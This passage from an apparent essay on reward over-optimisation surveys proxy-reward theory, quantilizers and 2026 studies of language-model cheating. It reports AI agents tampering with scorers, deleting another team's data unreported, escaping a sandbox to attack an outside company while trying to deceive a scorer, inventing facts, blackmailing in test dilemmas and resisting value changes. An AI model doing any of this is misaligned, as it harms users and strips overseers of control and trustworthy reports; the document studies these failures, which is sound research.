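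The proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly in four of the nine pairs, and true reward fell in one of those four. In the other five, the proxy measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road network, and true reward fell in four of them. This sample is too small to prove much, but the pattern fits the theory, in which ignoring a feature tends to do more damage than giving it somewhat too little weight.

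A proxy can appear harmless under one way of increasing optimisation strength and harmful under another. One Atari proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, is among the four that did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose for a while and then fell. In a traffic simulation, finer control of the cars lowered true reward but barely changed the proxy score, so someone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the decline.

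All this happened even though proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and found only one exception among the cases they tested, the merging cars with the speed proxy. The correlation was lower late in training than early on, but still high. It shows whether the runs that score best on one reward also score best on the other, but not how good the runs are, so it can stay high while the average true reward collapses.

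The sudden falls are worrying because they were hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. Language models that write code can show a similar threshold. In one environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), cheating was already common in a model with 7 billion parameters and more common in one with 14 billion. It appeared only in models that, when probed directly, also showed some grasp of what the flawed evaluator would accept.

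### A formula for the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures optimisation strength by the KL divergence from the starting model, a common scale that Pan and colleagues lacked. It fits a simple formula to the rise and fall of true reward.

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of such choices, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

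The simpler of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's average score counts as zero, then

gold reward = d(α − βd).

Here α is how fast true quality (the gold reward) rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Halving β doubles both the peak gold reward and the value of d at which it occurs.

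| d | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |

The two proxies would be hard to tell apart at d = 2. At d = 10, one has produced its best result and the other has lost everything it gained, although the optimisation was equally strong.

The formula represents proxy quality by α and β, and optimisation strength by d. The harmful term is βd², where d² is the KL divergence, so doubling β adds as much harm as doubling the divergence. If this formula is right, the harm is a product of the two and can't be attributed to one rather than the other.

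The numbers in the table are far beyond any that could be reached by sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data from no more than 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

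Gao and colleagues' other method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-fitting formula for this method is d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, which is one reason they warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead.

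They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers less and less like those the proxies were trained on. β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues, in which the larger agents did the damage. Perhaps the larger traffic agents found a plan that the smaller ones couldn't, whereas both language models could already write the kind of answer that a proxy scores too highly.

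The formula also gives some support for updating the proxy during training. Suppose developers split the same total distance of reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and use a new proxy in each. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k. New proxies can therefore recover some of the gold reward lost through the β term, but they don't correct errors that already lower α.

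*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different results after optimisation. A proxy's accuracy on test pairs is therefore a poor guide to its α and β.

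### The angle between two rewards

β can be fitted for a proxy only after someone has optimised against it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* instead uses one of the STARC distances, which doesn't depend on any training run. This distance is the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It is 0 degrees when they rank all policies in the same order and 180 degrees when the orders are opposite.

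Karwowski and colleagues worked with small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing angles from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy at a range of strengths, producing 30,400 data points in total. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Both this figure and the five out of nine that Pan and colleagues found depend on which proxies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

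Their explanation for the falls is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This also raises true reward as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true reward fastest. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along the face, which may lower true reward. A fall is more likely when the angle between the two directions is large, and each new face forces another change of direction, which may also cause a fall.

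The stopping rule mentioned earlier comes from the same geometric picture. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance through the solid falls below sin θ times the maximum possible rate. For an angle of 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls to 17% of the maximum, and for 30 degrees it must stop at 50%. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but using it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

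### Varying the proxy and the strength together

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth. If the two were exactly proportional, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the peak by only 41%. (For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slowness is better established than the exact curve.)

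In their theory, the best possible gain with M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Stronger optimisation therefore raises this limit only while K is below log M, and beyond that point only more data does. Developers should let K grow in step with log M, since a smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

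The theory also implies that if the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, pursuing it harder can waste effort but can't lower expected true reward, because the proxy is right on average about whatever the agent chooses. The falls in true reward that researchers see in practice presumably come from proxies that are overconfident about unfamiliar answers. The theory also makes a more favourable assumption than the model in which Marklund and colleagues derived catastrophe from too little information. It treats an answer that nobody has compared with anything as worth as much, on average, as one from the starting model, whereas in their model most outcomes that an untrained agent would never reach are worth almost nothing.

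More data also makes the proxy's score more trustworthy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the gain in proxy score that had no matching gain in gold reward. When the proxy chose the best of 64 answers, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Under reinforcement learning, the share ended up between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. But gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and always ended within a tenth of a standard deviation of its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty they used.

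Other experiments ended much worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model learned from a flawed verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Training used only 320 sampled answers per run. But more than half of the answers the verifier accepted at the start were wrong, so training only had to make the model give such wrong answers more often.

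*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a weak evaluator and training with a strong one. A model with 7 billion parameters answered medical and science questions, and the evaluator graded each answer against a checklist. A panel of three leading AI models then reviewed the checklist items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak evaluator, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak evaluator had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end, while the one trained with the strong evaluator was still improving. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak evaluator in much the same way, which agrees with Gao and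 colleagues' finding about model size.

These comparisons support the view that the flawed target causes the value loss, because only the evaluator differed between runs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar pair of runs, in which a model learned to take shortcuts under a flawed verifier but not under a stricter one. However, the weak evaluator was equally weak throughout training, and the share of undeserved credit grew only with further training.

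### Some errors are easier to exploit

A proxy can be badly wrong without giving the agent anything to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task small enough to calculate the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the role of the person asking. A 4-billion-parameter language model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it, and its true reward depends mainly on how accurately it names them. The researchers trained the same model against the exact reward and against various flawed evaluators, for 150 steps each.

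| What the evaluator checks | Chance it prefers the worse of two explanations | True reward after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right thing | 0% | 0.871 |
| The right thing, but it confuses some similar features | 3% | 0.825 |
| Whether the explanation names the relevant features, ignoring any extra ones | 13% | 0.692 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667 |
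| Only whether the explanation states the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The evaluator in the last row was no better than chance at choosing between explanations. It still did little harm, less than two evaluators that were much better at choosing, because there was almost no optimisation. The model already stated the right decision nearly every time, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its answers got full marks and it had nothing to learn from.

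The model could gradually exploit the evaluator that checked whether the named features were sufficient, because naming more features never makes an explanation less sufficient. By the end of training, the model was naming eight features in cases where three were enough, and the evaluator gave its explanations an average score of 0.940. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, software and settings, and this evaluator did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs. The size of the damage varied, and none of their five attempts to explain the variation succeeded.

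### Can a simulated reward stand in for human values?

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Real training also has a gap between what people reward and what they want. In an earlier experiment, for instance, people trained a robotic hand to grasp a ball, and it learned only to look as if it were grasping one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a limited network to capture, and the size difference imitates that gap. But the two models are still the same kind of network and may make some of the same errors. The experiments would count those shared errors as true quality, so they could easily understate how much people would lose.

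Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against outside AI judges, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. But the prompts on which gold reward levelled off rarely tested for some serious failures. When asked separately about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, models trained on a proxy that rewarded confident detail over honest uncertainty invented details in at least 97% of cases. Another proxy rewarded a show of diligence. One group of models trained on it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead, and the share they answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

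In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, strong AI judges preferred the model that had trained with the strong evaluator to the original model when they were given the checklist, but preferred the original without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The experiment can't show whether people gained or lost overall, because that depends on how much they care about each of these qualities.

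Even a hand-written true reward involves this sort of choice. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost went up. Pan and colleagues count this as harm from the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. A richer patient might say that the proxy was the right goal and that the larger networks gave better treatment.

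None of these simulated rewards can measure a catastrophe of the kind Marklund and colleagues describe, because the worst a model can do in most of the experiments is give a bad answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how proxy quality and optimisation strength combine than about how much people could lose. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formula might not hold for models that could.

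## Language models of 2025 and 2026: similar ability, different rates of cheating

In the training experiments, researchers kept a flawed proxy fixed and made the agent pursue it harder. Comparing AI companies' released models separates ability from aims less cleanly, because the companies change the data, the rewards and the size of a model all at once, but these are the models people use.

The most useful comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios of ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of behaviour that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario,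 an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent did what the request mentioned and ignored something else that people valued, much as agents in the formal models do when they optimise an incomplete proxy.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
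|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and within days Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. These two models, the most capable on the index, are both among the seven that cheat least. If ability alone made agents cheat, they should have some of the highest rates of cheating.

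Small gaps in the table don't mean much, because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent could average 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to explain this way.

An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no simple link between ability and cheating. AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, without prompting any model to cheat. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The differences between these three could be due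 to chance. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. All these figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including alignment training, and not on ability alone. Companies with the strongest models may also work hardest to stop them cheating. If so, Gray Swan's results are compatible with the finding by Pan and colleagues that larger agents often did worse with the same flawed proxy. The tracker can't show what would happen if a company made its model more capable without changing anything else about its training.

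### How much harm the cheating does

A cheating rate doesn't measure value loss, because it leaves out how much damage each incident does. Suppose one agent cheats in half its runs and each incident takes an hour to fix, for a total of 50 hours per hundred runs. Another agent cheats in only one run per hundred, but destroys a database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild. The second agent does 20 times as much damage despite its lower cheating rate.

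Real incidents vary at least this much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, in many ways besides cheating. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are presumably more likely to write about a dramatic failure than a dull one, so the true proportions may be quite different.

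A model's ability could affect how much harm its cheating does more than how often it cheats. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because they might find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. Rogero (2026) also argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. A weaker agent that cared just as much about its score couldn't have done this.

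The rate of cheating also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Their training had not changed in between, so it is risky to treat a low rate in one setting as evidence of what an agent wants in general.

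### What language models say they prefer

A more direct approach is to ask models which outcomes they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time and required it to choose one, with no option for a tie. They asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever outcome comes first.

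They then fit a utility function to the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability, using the bell curve. If the formula predicts the model's choices well, its preferences are coherent enough for a utility function to describe them.

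The fit was better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These models also chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open-ended questions. Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

Some of the preferences were far from human ones. The researchers estimated how a model trades one group's lives against another's by varying the number of lives, N, and fitting the curve a × ln N + b for each country. The curves implied that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This looks like what Cross and colleagues call a trade-off proxy, since it counts every life but weighs them in a way most people would reject.

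However, a mild preference between countries can produce an extreme exchange rate if the model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives, N. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, b is 0.23 higher for Japan, and the denominator in the formula above is 1. Given a choice between the same number of lives in each country, the model would choose Japan only 59% of the time. But it would take ten times as many American lives to make up the difference in utility.

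Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

Critics doubt that these answers reveal stable values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether stated preferences carry over to new cases when the details of a choice vary, and finds that larger models aren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. If so, one model may have several utility functions, and its distance from human preferences would depend on which one is active.

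Even a stable preference may have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced choices with seven models and got utility functions that predicted 94% of new choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

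AI judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, because urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. They also did worse work for plainly harmful causes, so the promised outcome can make some difference.

In terms of the step-counting example, these models rank world states, but their k for that ranking seems close to zero. Preferences that would be alarming in a powerful optimiser do little harm in a system that doesn't act on them. The evidence is limited, because better writing is only one way to pursue an outcome and the seven models didn't include the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

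### Changing conduct through training

Developers can retrain a single model in several ways, changing its conduct while leaving its ability much the same. Comparing the resulting versions separates conduct from ability more cleanly than comparing rival products. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly with two older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could serve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

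Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from a different dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

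The advice dataset also did better on a broader audit of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour elsewhere to match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such dilemmas and almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Two models with similarly good scores can therefore behave very differently in situations that nobody has tested. Cross and colleagues proved that something like this was possible, and here it happened without anyone designing a spike in a utility function.

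Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice dataset shows that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but developers still have to find out by experiment which training does.

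### Must safe motivations be human-like?

Well-behaved models may still have very strange motives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods will produce AIs with alien drives and that such AIs will destroy us. In his response, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds alien drives quite plausible but doubts that they would lead to disaster.

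He compares these AIs with image classifiers. A classifier can mislabel a picture that wouldn't fool a human, because it doesn't recognise things the way we do. It can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those it trained on. An AI's motives might likewise be odd and still produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually encounters.

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world nearly worthless to people. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and this refusal applies to actions, not to distant outcomes. For example, an agent with a rule against lying won't lie now, even if its honesty means that it will tell five lies later. Such a rule has to work whenever the agent has a real opportunity to do something dangerous, but it doesn't have to be right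 about every possible future.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many strange drives to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so to want ever more resources. Carlsmith replies that one such drive isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The AI's aversion to the necessary actions, or to the risk of failure, could outweigh what it hopes to gain, unless taking over is so easy that it has almost no downside for the AI.

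People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. If someone tells an AI to make money without breaking the law, its pursuit of money gives it a reason to look for harmful plans that are technically legal. The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring here, because an agent that optimises hard against a rule searches for cases where the rule fails, while ordinary photographs aren't chosen to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Carlsmith would therefore also limit the agent's dangerous options, so that its motives aren't the only safeguard. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people, and if we have to do so at first, he wants us to stop as soon as possible.

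## The quantilizer: an agent built to optimise less

Designers who don't trust an agent's motives can also limit how hard it searches. The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI safety. In an example from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a maximiser has the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same goal would pick at random among the better trading plans that a person might come up with. It works in four steps:

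1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Work down from the top, keeping actions until their combined base probability is q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

When q = 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might conceivably take.

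Suppose the step-counting assistant were a quantilizer choosing among the four kinds of year.

| q | Strength in bits | Chance of the fracture year | Owner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100% | 0.00 |

At q = 0.15 the assistant keeps the fracture year and all the years of long walks, and its owner does almost as well as possible. The Boltzmann version never gets the owner above about 0.56, whatever the value of k. It weights each year by its proxy score, and the fracture year scores more than three times as high as any other. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a hugely inflated score gets no more weight than a slightly inflated one.

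A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly log₂(1/q) bits, so it can be compared fairly with the Boltzmann assistant at the same divergence. At 3.5 bits, the Boltzmann assistant brings about the fracture year 43% of the time and the quantilizer about 1% of the time.

### A limit on unknown harms

A quantilizer limits harms that the proxy leaves out, even if nobody knows what they are. Give each action a harm of zero or more. The actions that the agent keeps have a combined base probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives

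expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

If the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. With q = 0.01 the limit is 1, which makes the guarantee worthless if harm can't exceed 1. The strength of the optimisation is log₂(1/q) bits, so each further bit doubles this limit. In this example, the guarantee is useful only below about 6.6 bits.

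Harm reaches the limit only if every harmful action ranks near the top. The fracture year ranks there, so its probability doubles with each bit of optimisation until it reaches 100%. If harmful actions were spread evenly through the ranking, quantilizing wouldn't make them any more likely.

No other strategy can offer the same guarantee and a higher expected proxy score. A strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely will break the limit if all the harm lies in that action. Among strategies that respect the limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score because it makes the top-ranked actions as likely as the limit allows before including any others.

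The guarantee is much less useful for protecting unnoticed benefits. Suppose nurses comfort patients on nine shifts in ten, and on the tenth they skip this and see more patients. A quantilizer that ranks shifts by the number of patients seen, with q = 0.1, will never comfort anybody. The share of shifts without comfort rises from 10% to 100%, the tenfold increase that the guarantee permits. If hidden harms and hidden benefits could both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation would keep any guarantee. If no action could do more than slight hidden harm, people might as well let the agent maximise.

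### Setting q from the proxy's error

The designer still has to choose q. Taylor showed that a limit on the proxy's average error is enough to choose it. Suppose this error is at most ε when actions come from the base distribution. Any overestimate counts as a harm in the guarantee above, so

expected true utility ≥ expected proxy utility − ε/q.

A smaller q raises the first term on the right but also raises the amount subtracted from it. For example, if proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is strongest when q is √(2ε).

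| Average error (ε) | Best q | Strength in bits | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 6.1 | 0.99 |

For a quantilizer, divergence determines how much optimisation is safe. A proxy whose error is a hundred times smaller justifies 3.3 more bits of optimisation. Average error is a poor guide to what a maximiser will do, but it is a better guide to a quantilizer, which can't single out one rare, terrible mistake. If a spike like the one Cross and colleagues describe has a base probability of one in a million, an agent with q = 0.001 will land on it at most one time in a thousand.

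In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed a version of this better suited to machine learning. The agent learns a probability distribution over possible utility functions, perhaps from examples of a task done well and badly, with human ratings. Developers test this distribution on examples held back from training and work out a generalisation bound, which is a limit on its average error in predicting people's true utility for ordinary plans. Optimising can multiply this error by up to 1/q. The agent therefore considers every utility function that would keep the error within the larger limit, and chooses the mixture of plans with the best expected utility in the worst case. The result is often a quantilizer, though sometimes the agent also avoids the very highest-ranked plans because its estimates of them are too uncertain.

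Developers could measure the limit with held-back data or derive it from theory, but theoretical limits can be very loose. In Gillen's example of a network that reads handwritten digits, the theoretical limit on the error rate was about 16%, while the real rate was around 1.8%. If permitted harm is proportional to 1/q, a limit nine times too high reduces the optimisation the agent can apply by about three bits.

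One commenter objected that nearly every way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some worst case, so the question is which worst case to prepare for. Gillen agreed, but thought this worst case was the right one to choose, because the agent gets as much value as it can without selecting for errors in its proxy, and developers can find the limit without guessing. Another commenter worried that an agent could become completely certain of a mistaken account of human values. Gillen replied that the agent's distribution over utility functions stays fixed once it is in use. This prevents false certainty, but it also means the agent can't keep learning what people want, as Marklund and colleagues recommend it should.

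### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers of language models usually use a KL penalty instead of a cut-off to keep the model's behaviour fairly close to what it was before this stage of training. Kwa and colleagues proved that rare, extreme scores can make this penalty ineffective.

Suppose scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ when t is large. A model could behave normally 99% of the time and give an answer that scores above 1,000 the other 1%. This raises its average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.2 bits. If the model instead gives an answer that scores above a million one time in 100,000, its average score rises by at least as much, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004 bits. With a light tail, where scores above t have probability e^(−t), either strategy would have a KL divergence of about 14 bits.

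In the heavy-tailed case, a model that has reached a fixed limit on KL divergence can still raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme. Kwa and colleagues expect it to stay within the limit by giving worse ordinary answers.

Quantilizers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that chooses at random among options whose proxy score is above some threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to what it would be with no threshold. This is because most options above a very high threshold have enormous errors, and these options are no better than ordinary ones.

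Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on true utility. In one example, true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about options with a true utility above 1 or below −1, but makes large random errors about those in between. These errors average zero, but nearly all the highest scores still go to options in the middle range that happen to have large positive errors. The true utility of the agent's choices therefore stays below about 1, however hard it selects.

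Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would exploit the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores seemed to have light tails, and found it fairly hard to exploit. Producing the best text from this search 1% of the time would take about 19 bits of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They note that a better search might find a stronger exploit. They also doubt that the KL penalty alone can explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

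Capping the reward to prevent the heavy-tailed failure has a drawback when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. A trading agent whose measured profits and losses were capped would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A penalty that depends on the quality of the proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, and its size depends on how good the proxy is. They measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that a base policy produces. They then prove that

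true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of its rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average ratio between new and old probabilities, minus 1, where the average is over what the new policy does. In the heavy-tailed example above, the two strategies have tiny KL divergences, but χ² is about 100,000 for the first and 100 million for the second.

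The theorem also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, for which χ² is at most 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve under the base distribution, the guaranteed gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations, is as follows.

| q | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | None | 1.27 |
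| 0.001 | None | None |

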